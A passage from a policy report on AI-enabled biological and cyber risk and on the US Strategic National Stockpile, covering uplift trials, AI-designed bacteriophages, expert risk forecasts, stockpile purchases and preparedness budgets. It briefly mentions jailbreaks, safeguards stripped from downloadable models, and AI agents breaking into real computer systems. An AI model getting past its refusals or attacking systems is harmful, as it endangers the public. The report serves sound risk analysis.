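Participants in the trial had some advantages over an attacker, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use a newer model. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

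AI companies' own tests have produced larger numbers. *How to solve AI biosecurity* says that in May 2025 Anthropic reported a 2.53-fold improvement in people's performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons when they used Claude Opus 4, and turned on stronger safeguards. The trial covered only acquisition and planning, so the benefit it found could disappear in laboratory work. The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret. *AI and biological risk* summarises a criticism by the research group Epoch AI, which noted that Anthropic had set its threshold for serious risk at a fivefold improvement. People without the model scored 25 per cent, so a fivefold improvement would have required an impossible score of 125 per cent. When a company says that a model has crossed or come close to a capability threshold, it is making a cautious judgement about when to add safeguards,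 not estimating how much more likely an attack has become.

### Viruses written by AI

Scientists have long been able to copy existing viruses. In the Stanford experiment that Kaelber cites, King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI to write new viruses (*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, 2026). Their model, Evo, learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They gave it extra training on a virus that infects only *E. coli* bacteria and on about 15,000 of its relatives. Evo produced some 700,000 possible genomes, according to The New York Times (2026). The team built 285 of the most promising, and 16 worked. Some of the new viruses multiplied faster than the natural one.

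To keep the results harmless to people, the team left viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and fungi out of the training data, and chose a virus that has only 11 genes and that biologists have studied for almost a century. Even in such a simple genome, a single mutation can stop the virus from working. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who was not involved, told The New York Times that the new viruses were not radically new and relied on the same biology as natural ones. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of scientific manuscripts, complained that the team had not compared Evo with simpler methods. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much AI contributed to the success.

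The experiment therefore does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus, as Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out. Such a virus has to enter human cells, survive the immune system and pass from one person to the next. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) says that designing an agent that spreads is harder with current AI than designing a poisonous molecule. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* reports that the National Academies thought AI tools could already design toxins, or would soon be able to. A toxin can kill many people but does not spread from its victims to others, so AI's most immediate contribution may be to less catastrophic attacks.

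Kaelber, who doubts that AI can invent a virus from nothing, is more concerned about falling costs. Writing in War on the Rocks, he gives the example of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. In 2022 about one design in a thousand worked, and by 2025 about half did, so a team may now need to test only two to find a good one. The tools help companies develop medicines, but they also let a small team attempt work that used to require a large one. Kaelber expects the success rate for designing whole viruses to rise too.

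This suggests that AI may help skilled people more than beginners, at least for now. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says AI amplifies existing expertise, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. Experts in the article see organisations that already have laboratories as the more immediate risk, which a trial with undergraduates cannot measure.

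### Why some biologists are not worried

Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses on a computer and evaluates AI tools for designing proteins, is confident that nobody will kill millions of people with an AI-designed virus for at least a few decades. Belshaw quotes Wilke's essay at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*.

Wilke's main argument is that more lethal viruses generally spread less easily. Seasonal influenza infects the upper airways and passes easily between people. Bird flu infects the lower lungs, which makes people sicker but limits how far it spreads. Scientists have not done the basic research that would show how to avoid this trade-off, and Wilke considers it magical thinking to expect AI to find the answer without experiments. He adds that the most lethal virus would not cause the most deaths. COVID-19 spread widely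 partly because many people had mild cases and carried on as normal. He doubts that a designed virus could do more damage than COVID-19.

The point about missing experiments is strong, because AI models learn from data and nobody has collected the data they would need. The trade-off is less strict than it may sound, since smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still spread from person to person for centuries. Wilke's argument also applies only to designed viruses, so it does not rule out AI helping someone to make a known one. And an upper limit as bad as COVID-19 would still justify a great deal of preparation. Wilke himself recommends disease surveillance, vaccination, research into faster vaccines and new antivirals, and cleaner indoor air, which is close to what all-hazards planners want.

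Kaelber thinks Wilke and David Bellamy, another expert on AI and virus design, are so dismissive that they encourage complacency. Both sides agree that AI cannot yet create something unlike any known virus, but they disagree about whether altered versions of known viruses are dangerous enough to plan for.

Other sceptics point to motive. The laboratory practitioners whom Olvera interviewed think biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons, as well as hard to make. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people do not want to commit terrorism and that the few who do rarely have the expertise. AI could increase the number of people with both the motive and the ability, but only by helping those who want to cause mass death, and there may be very few of them. In *The Continued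 Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni gives the poor quality of much AI output as a reason for doubt, but this is a weaker reason because the quality may improve.

### What experts think the yearly chance is

Nobody can calculate the chance of an attack from past cases, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then gave new estimates under various assumptions about AI. Later, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked another group a similar question before and after its members learned the results of the laboratory trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows the median answers. The last column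 assumes that the yearly chance stays the same for thirty years.

| Assumption | Yearly chance | Chance of at least one in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Second group, after seeing the trial results | 0.2% | 6% |
| First group, no assumption about AI | 0.3% | 9% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 11% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, without those safeguards | 1.25% | 31% |
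| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% | 36% |

The safeguards in the table are closed models with protection against jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's refusals) and a legal duty on DNA companies to screen orders and customers. These experts estimate that the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. This strongly supports putting prevention first, but anyone can already download some capable models and remove their safeguards.

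Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the yearly chance is already 1.5 per cent. However, Parry and colleagues began their survey after o3 had reached that level, and their group still gave a median of 0.3 per cent before it saw the trial results. These forecasters do not seem to have thought that a high score on a virology test made an epidemic five times as likely. The comparison is rough because the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. It counted laboratory accidents too, so part of even the lowest estimate reflects accidents rather than attacks.

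Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on the virology test but overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the trial's AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure, and virologists expected 40 per cent. Forecasters also disagreed widely about the risk. In the second survey, a quarter of them put the yearly chance of a large outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more.

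That range is wide enough to change a spending decision. The preparedness programme in the earlier example costs $5 billion a year. If it would prevent half the losses from a $1 trillion epidemic, it breaks even when the yearly chance of that epidemic is 1 per cent, so it is worth funding at 1.5 per cent but not at 0.3 per cent. For a $10 trillion epidemic it would break even at 0.1 per cent, but an epidemic that large is also less likely than one that just passes 100,000 deaths. A minister using the surveys therefore also needs an estimate of how severe the outbreak would be.

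### Cyberattacks are easier to measure

OpenAI has since classified GPT-6 Astra at Critical, its highest danger level for cyberattacks. A model can do most or all of the work of a cyberattack because the attack takes place on computers. When a chatbot advises on biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work.

Tests of cyber ability are therefore closer to a real attack. Researchers can build a copy of a company's network, known as a cyber range, and see how far a model gets when told to attack it. The results can still mislead if nobody defends the range, since real staff might notice the intruder and disconnect the system. Because OpenAI tests models with most of their refusals removed, the Critical classification is better evidence of what Astra could do for an attacker than of how many attacks will happen.

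Real attacks can supply some of that missing information. Suppose a country's hospitals suffer 200 serious attacks in an ordinary year. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 30, so if AI raised it by a third, to about 267, officials could see the change within a year. They would still have to find out whether AI was the cause, because the attacks might have increased for another reason, such as criminals finding a new way to get paid.

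Biological attacks are so rare that officials have almost no past cases from which to estimate the danger. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is equally likely to be 0.3 per cent or 1.5 per cent, and then 20 years pass without one. The chance of such a quiet period is 94 per cent if the lower figure is right and 74 per cent if the higher one is, so the analyst should now favour the lower figure, but only by 56 to 44. A legislature would be tempted to cut the preparedness budget after 20 quiet years, even though they are weak evidence about the size of the danger.

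It may be hard to tell what AI contributed, even to a known plot. In India, police investigated a doctor and others who allegedly used chatbots to look for information about making ricin, a deadly toxin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them, according to Digi24. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has begun a biological weapons project by itself. Agents have, however, already broken into real computer systems.

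Counting ordinary cyberattacks also has a limit, because a steady record of attacks on single hospitals would not show how likely a rare event is, such as forty hospitals failing at once. For that kind of catastrophe, cyber planners have to rely on judgement almost as much as biological planners do.

### Less time to react

AI may also give governments less warning. A large weapons programme employs many scientists and buys a lot of equipment, which intelligence agencies can notice. If better design tools let a smaller team do the same work, there will be fewer signs, and more automation could reduce them further. NTI's *Risky Business* suggests that AI might run biological research in automated laboratories, with no humans involved, within a decade.

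Governments may also get little warning that the technology has become more dangerous. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that researchers do not know how quickly an early ability to design viruses would develop into a full one. They also do not know whether leaving human viruses out of the training data, as the Evo team did, would stop a model from learning to design them. In cybersecurity, a model that can both find and exploit a software flaw could attack before the software's maker knows the flaw exists.

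Defenders can use AI as well. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* (Adalja, Pannu and Inglesby, 2026) cites a former head of the drug company Sanofi, who said that AI was cutting the time for early drug discovery by 30 to 50 per cent. Companies would still have to test the drug in people and manufacture it. Progress is slower in biodefence because companies, universities and government laboratories hold the necessary data separately, and because regulators, whose approval attackers do not need, have few agreed ways to judge evidence that comes from AI.

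### What evidence would settle it

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would do the most to show how much AI helps beginners. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. Their median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk rose to 0.7 per cent, and to 1.3 per cent if half the people with AI succeeded. The forecasters expected lower success rates with AI, of 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

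A new trial would have to be much larger to detect a modest effect. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI and AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Giving a smaller group more time might be cheaper, because more of them would finish. Separate trials should test people who already have laboratory training, since AI may help them more. Crook would also like to know whether Evo does as well when trained on other groups of viruses, which scientists could test with viruses that are harmless to people.

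Even a perfect trial would measure only ability. To estimate a yearly risk, researchers also need to know how many people would try and how often they would fail for other reasons. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a method that combines test results with historical cases and expert estimates. Data on near misses would improve those estimates, because near misses happen far more often than epidemics. AI companies could report how many accounts they close for serious biological misuse, and DNA suppliers could report how many orders they refuse. For cyberattacks, governments could track how soon flaws are first used after they are discovered, and how many organisations each attack disables. A rise in the number of organisations disabled per attack would be an early sign that ransomware was moving closer to causing the simultaneous outage that hospitals fear.

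## Do stockpiles work against an agent nobody has seen?

The managers of a medical stockpile have to place orders years ahead, without knowing which agent an attacker would use. The Strategic National Stockpile (SNS) holds medicines for a fairly fixed list of threats. If Kaelber is right, an AI-assisted outbreak would probably involve an altered version of a known virus, which a stored drug might or might not treat. Esvelt fears a worse case, in which an attacker releases a series of variants designed to evade vaccines. The value of the stockpile therefore depends on how well a medicine bought for one agent works against another, and on what else the government could buy with the same money.

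### From a threat assessment to a hospital

The Department of Homeland Security lists the agents that could threaten national security, and HHS then assesses the harm each could do and decides which medicines are needed. Officials set a target quantity by imagining a particular attack. If they plan for releases that expose a million people in each of three cities, and everyone exposed needs a course of antibiotics, the target is three million courses.

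A company then has to make the medicine. The government can guarantee the company a sale by using Project BioShield to buy the medicine while it is still in late development. The Food and Drug Administration can authorise its use in an emergency before granting full approval. BARDA usually makes the first purchase, and the SNS then stores the medicine and pays to replace it.

*Public Health Preparedness* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes how officials used to choose products for the stockpile. Experts scored each product on how critical it would be in an emergency, how many other threats it could address, how well it worked, how easy it was to maintain and how easily staff could use it. A drug that treated several diseases could therefore gain points for its breadth, but it competed with drugs that were indispensable against one disease.

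Each review took about a year and guided purchases three years ahead. The 2016 review, for example, recommended what to buy in 2019. On that timetable, officials who first identified a threat in 2026 would buy a medicine for it in 2029.

The goods stay in storage until ASPR approves a state's request, and state and local staff then take them to hospitals and clinics.

### The cost of keeping a stock level

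Suppose the government wants to hold 10 million courses of a drug that costs $50 a course and lasts five years. The first purchase costs $500 million, and the government has to replace the whole stock every five years. Over 20 years it makes four such purchases and spends $2 billion, an average of $100 million a year, even if no patient ever takes the drug.

The yearly cost of a stockpile depends heavily on shelf life, which GAO puts at four years for an anthrax vaccine and seven for a smallpox pill. At the same price and quantity, replacing stock every four years would cost $125 million a year, compared with about $71 million for every seven years. Regulators can sometimes extend an expiry date after testing old stock, which is one of the cheapest ways to enlarge a stockpile.

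In recent years, the SNS spent about a third of its money on overheads such as warehouses, guards and staff. At that rate, $100 million of drugs would require another $50 million in overheads.

The example also assumes that officials spread their purchases over five years. If they buy everything at once, perhaps with emergency money after a scare, the whole stock expires together and they have to spend the next $500 million in a single year. Rotation can reduce this problem for ordinary medicines such as antibiotics, which a warehouse can pass to hospitals a year before they expire and replace with fresh ones. It doesn't work for smallpox pills, because hospitals have no routine use for them.

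Replacement costs also make it hard to add anything new. SNS officials told GAO that for many years much of their regular funding went to maintaining existing stock.

### What the money bought

From 2015 to 2021, HHS committed about $4.8 billion to medicines and supplies for the SNS, excluding COVID-19 relief funds. Nearly $3.5 billion was for anthrax and smallpox products. About $6 million, or 0.1 per cent of the total, was for protective equipment such as masks and gowns.

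The imbalance has reasonable explanations. Both diseases have been priorities for many years, and companies had developed several products against them, while products for other threats were still in development. Some anthrax medicines also work against plague and tularaemia, two other bacterial diseases. But part of the money paid to keep factories open. The 2016 review named five products that the government should buy to keep their production lines active, and four of them were for anthrax or smallpox. All four came from one manufacturer, which received $1.7 billion over the seven years and had the US government as its main customer.

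A company that supplies a government's stockpile benefits if the stockpile is large and its contents rarely change. Its papers on the value of stockpiling may be accurate, but the government should check them against evidence from people who don't sell to it.

ASPR officials also keep the list stable because manufacturers need predictable demand. Most of the recommended products and quantities were the same in 2015 and 2021. In their paper on AI and countermeasures, Adalja and colleagues note that drug development depends on predictability, but outbreaks and attacks are very hard to predict. A list that changed every year would follow the danger more closely, but few companies would invest in making the products on it.

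In July 2021, the Strategic National Stockpile held most of the recommended types of product, but less than the recommended quantity of most of them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the exact shortfalls secret. One official from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, told the Government Accountability Office that meeting every target would cost billions of dollars more each year. For five types of countermeasure, officials could not identify any treatment to buy.

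ASPR did not complete the 2017, 2018 and 2019 reviews, which should have guided purchases for 2020 to 2022. It was reorganising the expert committee and had made nobody responsible for finishing them. Officials relied instead on the 2016 review and on instructions from the head of ASPR. When the reviews resumed, ASPR wrote them with little help from outside experts and listed every gap without saying which mattered most.

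ASPR has since fixed much of this process. It sent Congress reviews in 2023 and 2024 that rank the risks, and it adopted new procedures in June 2024. These changes led GAO to close all three of its recommendations. Congress now has a clearer picture of the gaps in the stockpile, but officials still need money to fill them.

### Five outbreaks that planners had not stocked for

Since 2009, the SNS has responded to five outbreaks that differed in some way from the threats on its list. None was an attack, but they are the best available evidence of how the stockpile performs against unexpected threats. The table draws on accounts by GAO and the HHS inspector general.

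| Outbreak | What was unfamiliar | What the SNS supplied |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | A new strain of a virus that planners expected | Millions of doses of antiviral drugs already in stock, and protective equipment |
| Ebola, 2014 | A known virus with no approved vaccine or drug | Protective equipment and staff |
| Zika, 2016 | A known virus with no approved vaccine or drug | Insect repellent and prevention kits, which it obtained during the outbreak |
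| COVID-19, 2020 | A new virus | Masks, gowns and gloves, which soon ran out |
| Mpox, 2022 | A relative of smallpox | Smallpox vaccines already in stock |

Stored medicines were useful when the new agent was closely related to one that planners had prepared for, as in 2009 and 2022. This is encouraging if attackers mainly alter known viruses, but less so if they choose alterations that defeat the stored drugs, because nobody designed the natural viruses to do that. For Ebola, Zika and COVID-19, the SNS had to rely on simple goods that work without a matching drug, and it held few of them.

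### The masks

The HHS inspector general's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) examines the COVID-19 response. It assesses separately how well the stockpile delivered its supplies and whether it held the right ones, and reaches opposite conclusions on the two questions.

Delivery went fairly well. Between 11 and 24 March 2020, the US Strategic National Stockpile (SNS) sent out about 90 per cent of its relevant stock in three shipments to every jurisdiction. The shipments included about 12 million N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, and 30 million other face masks. If a million health workers had each used one N95 a day, the N95s would have lasted about 12 days.

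The SNS had also released protective equipment during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Afterwards, officials treated masks as something hospitals could buy for themselves. Greg Burel, who ran the stockpile at the time, told Congress that the expert committee had advised against buying such goods without extra money, so that the SNS could concentrate on products nobody else sold. GAO found no commitment above $1 million for protective equipment between 2015 and 2019, so the SNS made no large purchase to replace its masks in the five years before COVID-19.

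Hospitals, states and manufacturers had all kept small inventories to save money, and much of the production was abroad. Small inventories made sense for a local emergency, when a hospital short of masks can order from a supplier in another state, but in a pandemic every hospital orders at once. Some hospitals ended up buying protective equipment from paint stores and beauty salons.

The SNS had hardly any testing supplies because planners had prepared mainly for influenza and expected to recognise patients by their symptoms. The coronavirus also spread from people without symptoms, and health workers needed tests to find them. A plan can therefore fail against an unfamiliar agent even if every stockpiled drug works as intended.

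The government then stocked up for COVID-19, with ASPR committing about $5.5 billion of relief money in 2020 and 2021 to ventilators and protective equipment for the SNS. Until they expire, the masks will help against other airborne diseases, but the ventilators are useful only for illnesses that impair breathing, and only with trained staff to run them.

HHS OIG made six recommendations, including one for a strategic plan that defines the SNS's role in a pandemic. All six were still open in April 2026, according to HHS OIG's entry on the federal oversight website.

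### Whether states can get the goods and use them

A stockpiled medicine helps only if states know how to request it. For GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024), officials in all 62 jurisdictions that receive federal preparedness funds (the states, four large localities, and eight territories and associated states) answered a survey about COVID-19 and mpox. They reported trouble finding out what the SNS held, requesting it, and understanding which federal agency did what. The main guidance document dated from 2014, four years before ASPR took over the stockpile. GAO notes that the confusion delayed supplies. Some tribal officials also said they lacked the buildings to receive and store deliveries.

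HHS has created an office to work with the states and a system for tracking their requests. Both should help in an outbreak with an unknown cause, when officials will have less time to look up the rules.

More recent audits were narrower, covering physical security and inventory records. HHS OIG's *Audits of Strategic National Stockpile Sites* examined five warehouses and ended in July 2025. The auditors asked ASPR to correct the record of one sampled item and complete a yearly inventory check, and ASPR did both. At the last site, they found every item they looked for, according to HHS OIG's *ASPR Established Adequate Controls for Maintaining Physical Security and Inventory Records*. These are good results, especially since earlier audits had found items in the wrong place, but a warehouse could pass these audits even if it stocked the wrong medicines.

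The federal government now wants states to hold more of the supplies that anyone can buy, such as protective equipment, and ASPR began helping them do so after an executive order in March 2025. ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* reports that a growing number of states and localities have such stocks, while others are planning them. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the SNS gives priority to specialised products that are hard to obtain elsewhere.

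Local stocks can reach a hospital within hours, and states know their hospitals better than the federal government does. But this division of labour resembles the one that failed in 2020, when the SNS left others to stockpile masks and they hadn't. It will work better only if the states buy the supplies and replace them. GAO has recommended that ASPR and the CDC collect and analyse information on what each jurisdiction can do, and both recommendations were still open when it last reported on them in 2026. Until the agencies do this, federal officials may be relying on state supplies that don't exist.

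If an outbreak begins in two states, a central reserve can also send them most of what it has. If the supplies were split among 50 state reserves, governors might lend each other masks, but they would be reluctant to do so while the disease was heading their way.

### Supplies that work against many agents

Respirators, air filters and far-UVC light don't require scientists to identify the agent first. A well-fitted respirator filters out particles whether they carry influenza, a new coronavirus or an engineered virus. Air filters work in a similar way and can stay in use all year. Far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, can inactivate microbes in the air, and its supporters hope to use it in occupied rooms.

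The main advocates of physical protection are Jacob Swett and Aman Patel, who work for Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that promotes such technologies. Their proposal for rebuilding.tech criticises the federal "one bug, one drug" approach, in which each new threat needs its own development project that takes years and often costs billions of dollars. They think physical protection could be much cheaper, and note that it has no established place in the government's advanced research programme. They give no trial results or cost figures to support the comparison, so for now their argument depends on how the equipment works.

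A broad measure can be a better purchase than a drug that works against only one agent. Suppose the drug would prevent 60 per cent of deaths from that agent, and there is a 10 per cent chance that an attacker would choose it. On average, the drug prevents 6 per cent of deaths. Respirators for essential workers might prevent only 15 per cent of deaths, but they would do so for any airborne agent. If the chance of an airborne attack is 70 per cent, they prevent 10.5 per cent of deaths on average. The drug becomes the better choice only if the chance of an attack with its agent exceeds 17.5 per cent.

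The respirators may be cheaper to maintain as well. Ten million reusable ones that cost $40 each and last ten years would cost $40 million a year, not counting replacement filters, compared with $100 million for the drug in the earlier example. However, people have to wear them properly for weeks, and respirators don't protect against contaminated food or help someone who is already ill.

Drugs against named agents are also worth keeping because they may deter attackers. If the government sold its anthrax medicines to buy respirators, the chance of an anthrax attack might rise. This supports keeping a reasonable amount of each important drug, but it doesn't justify spending nearly three-quarters of the money on two diseases.

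Broad-spectrum drugs fall between the two. Many antibiotics work against a range of bacteria but not against viruses, and most antivirals work against only a few viruses. Some medicines treat the damage an infection causes instead of attacking the microbe. Dexamethasone, a cheap, decades-old steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third in Britain's RECOVERY trial. Nobody had bought it for use against a coronavirus, and doctors couldn't be sure it would help until they tested it.

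A newer federal reserve may be useful for this reason. In August 2025, the president ordered ASPR to fill a reserve of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make medicines work. ASPR's *Strengthening America’s Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the first ingredients arrived at the end of 2025. The reserve now includes ingredients for antibiotics, steroids, painkillers and drugs that open the airways. Officials chose them to prevent shortages of everyday medicines, but hospitals would need many of the same drugs for patients with an unknown disease. Factories would still have to turn the ingredients into pills and injections, so the reserve depends on ASPR's effort to bring drug manufacturing back to the United States.

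### A vaccine in 100 days

The alternative to storing a medicine is to make one after the attack. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development, aims for a vaccine within 100 days, a goal the G7 has endorsed. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised in Britain and the United States about 11 months after the virus's genome was published.

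CEPI hopes to save time by doing much of the work beforehand. Viruses come in families whose members share many features. Scientists can study one or two members of each family closely, work out which part of the virus a vaccine should target, and prepare the manufacturing method. If an unfamiliar virus from the same family appears, they can adapt a design they already understand. This approach suits the altered viruses that worry Kaelber better than a toxin or a virus that someone has changed in exactly the places a vaccine would target.

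Coller thinks the goal suits a natural outbreak in one place better than an attack. The simple arithmetic in the table shows how much the difference matters. It starts on the day scientists identify the virus, when the natural outbreak has infected 10 people and the attack has infected 1,000 in several cities.

| Infected when scientists identify the virus | Total on day 100 if infections double every week | Total on day 100 if they double every two weeks |
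|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200,000 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 20 million | 140,000 |

If infections double weekly, the attack reaches any given size about 46 days sooner, which removes nearly half the time a 100-day vaccine programme allows. Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home or become immune, so the largest figure is too high, but the head start remains. Once the vaccine is ready on day 100, factories still have to make hundreds of millions of doses, and nurses have to give them.

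The last column supports a combined approach. If respirators, cleaner air and isolation made infections take twice as long to double, an attack that began with 1,000 cases would reach 140,000 by day 100, fewer than a natural outbreak that began with 10 and spread unchecked. Physical protection is therefore most useful while people wait for a vaccine. It also has to be in place on the first day, because hospitals might not be able to buy it once everyone wants it.

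The Congressional Research Service notes that successful rapid-manufacturing methods could reduce the amount of vaccine the Strategic National Stockpile needs to store, but that it will have to keep stockpiling until those methods are proven to work.

### What AI can speed up

Researchers already use AI to design antibodies, choose the part of a virus that a vaccine should target, and search millions of molecules for a possible drug. Adalja and colleagues cite a former head of Sanofi, who said that AI was also cutting the cost of early discovery by 25 to 50 per cent, in an industry where about 90 per cent of early-stage projects fail. His figures describe a commercial drug company, which usually works on diseases with plenty of patients and data.

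Designing a vaccine faster may save less time in an emergency than it seems. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, partly because scientists had spent years studying related viruses. Most of the following 11 months went on testing and manufacture. If a vaccine takes 300 days and design accounts for 30 of them, halving the design time saves 15 days. AI would help more with an unfamiliar virus, where nobody knows what to target, but it would have less data to learn from.

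Much of the existing data is scattered among separate organisations, and few scientists publish failed experiments. Adalja and colleagues support proposals for a single entry point to biological data, common standards set by a federal agency, and automated laboratories to produce new data in a consistent form. They would restrict access to the small share of data that could help someone make a weapon.

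Testing is harder to speed up. Doctors cannot deliberately infect people with a lethal disease, so regulators sometimes judge a medicine for such a threat by its effect on animals. Animal studies are slow and expensive, and animals often respond differently from people. Computer simulations may eventually replace some animal studies, once regulators agree how to judge the results. There are also few good records of how patients fared with diseases such as Nipah, which is highly lethal and appears mostly in small outbreaks in poorer regions. AI can help plan a clinical trial, but researchers must still wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond.

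AI can improve manufacturing schedules and predict machine breakdowns, but it cannot replace missing factories. This is why Coller and the Harvard team want the government to pay for production lines in advance.

AI may be most useful before an outbreak. The US Defense Department's GUIDE programme uses it to build a library of possible medicines that scientists could develop further if a threat appeared. Other researchers have used computers to design antibodies intended to work against dozens of variants at once, including some that don't yet exist. Designs don't expire as stockpiled pills do, and storing another thousand costs very little. But they are far from being usable medicines, so the government would have to take the best ones through animal studies and early safety trials in people before an emergency. Few companies would pay for that without a guaranteed buyer.

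### A fair test of a stockpile

Most of the SNS's anthrax vaccine expires unused because nobody has launched a large anthrax attack, so the expired doses are not a fair reason to call the stockpile a failure. COVID-19 alone is not a fair test either. Officials had bought what their plans called for, and a stockpile designed around that pandemic might do badly in the next emergency.

A better test would use varied emergency scenarios, written by people who neither manage the Strategic National Stockpile nor sell to it, and kept secret from its managers until the test began. A third of the scenarios might involve agents on the official list, a third altered relatives of those agents, and a third something unfamiliar. For each scenario, the testers would estimate how many of the people at risk could receive something useful by day 3, day 14 and day 60. They would also ask a few states, without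 warning, to request a real shipment and deliver it to a hospital.

The results should show what each kind of purchase contributes. Suppose the present stock would reach 80 per cent of the people at risk from a listed agent, 40 per cent for an altered relative and 10 per cent for an unfamiliar agent. If the government moved some of the money to respirators and broad-spectrum drugs, the figures might become 65, 50 and 40 per cent. The average across the three cases would rise from 43 to 52 per cent, but the stock would reach fewer of the people exposed to a listed agent. The second stock makes more sense if officials expect AI to widen the range of possible agents, and the first if they think anthrax and smallpox are by far the most likely weapons.

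Some secrecy would be necessary, because an attacker could use a full report to decide which agents to choose. In 2022, GAO gave officials a confidential version of its report in August and published another in October without the sensitive quantities. ASPR could do the same with its test results. Before voting on the budget, members of Congress would then know how the stockpile would perform against an agent that nobody had planned for.

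## Does the money last through quiet years?

Testing the stockpile would help only if Congress then paid to fill the gaps. Advocates of protected funding expect Congress to pay after a disaster and lose interest in the quiet years that follow, since voters reward relief more than preparation. Grants that help states and hospitals prepare fit this pattern, having lost much of their value after the early 2000s, but funding for the programmes that develop and buy medicines has held up fairly well since the COVID-19 pandemic.

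### Emergency money and ordinary money

Congress often funds preparedness soon after a crisis begins. It authorised yearly grants to state and local health departments in 2002, shortly after the September 11 and anthrax attacks. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the government declared an emergency on 26 April and Congress approved extra money in June, according to CDC's *PHEP Timeline*.

COVID-19 produced a much larger swing in funding. ASPR's centre for medical supply chains invested more than $18 billion of emergency money between 2020 and 2023, an average of about $4.5 billion a year. The centre's regular budget line first received money in 2024, when Congress gave it $10 million. It has received the same amount each year since, although the president has asked for about $335 million for 2027, mainly for the new reserve of drug ingredients.

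A government should stop emergency spending when the emergency ends, and it has to build a mask factory only once, so that fall doesn't prove neglect. It is fairer to judge a government by whether its regular budget keeps the equipment and skills in working order. By that standard, ASPR failed on ventilator training. From 2021, the agency and a professional association taught hospital staff to use the stockpile's ventilators in quarterly webinars, which 1,177 people attended in the 2024 fiscal year. Another 584 attended two sessions early in the next year. The webinars then stopped because ASPR had no contract for more, though its training videos are still online.

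### Five budgets compared

The table leaves out emergency money. The early figures for the two grant programmes come from Homeland Security Today's *States’ Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*, the stockpile's 2020 figure from the Congressional Research Service, and the rest from ASPR. The last column is a rough conversion that uses US consumer prices and assumes they rise by 3 per cent in 2026.

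| Programme | Fiscal year | Budget at the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| State health emergency grants | 2002 | $940 million | $1,730 million |
| | 2016 | $651 million | $900 million |
| Hospital preparedness grants | 2004 | $515 million | $900 million |
| | 2016 | $255 million | $350 million |
| | 2026 | $240 million | $240 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 2020 | $705 million | $900 million |
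| | 2023 | $965 million | $1,050 million |
| | 2026 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| BARDA | 2023 | $950 million | $1,030 million |
| | 2026 | $1,050 million | $1,050 million |
| Project BioShield | 2023 | $820 million | $890 million |
| | 2026 | $850 million | $850 million |

The two grant programmes fit the claim well. State grants lost almost half their value between 2002 and 2016. Hospital grants lost more than 70 per cent between 2004 and 2026, although the 2026 figure may leave out some running costs that the earlier ones included. Hospitals received about $332 million in 2013, according to HHS's *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, and the programme's regular budget was lower three years later, despite the Ebola outbreak in between.

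So far, the other three programmes don't fit the claim well. After inflation, the stockpile's budget is about 11 per cent larger than the one Congress set just before COVID-19. Since 2023, BARDA's budget has roughly kept up with prices, while those of the stockpile and Project BioShield have each lost about 5 per cent of their purchasing power. Such a slow loss is easy to miss because the dollar figure keeps rising. If Congress held the stockpile's budget at $1 billion and prices rose by 3 per cent a year, it would buy less in 2030 than it did in 2020.

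One likely reason for the difference is that some drug companies sell only to the government, so they have a strong incentive to lobby for the programmes that buy from them. Hospital grants pay for planning and training across the country. A hospital that loses its grant can do less of both, and few people will notice until an emergency.

### The fight over the 2027 budget

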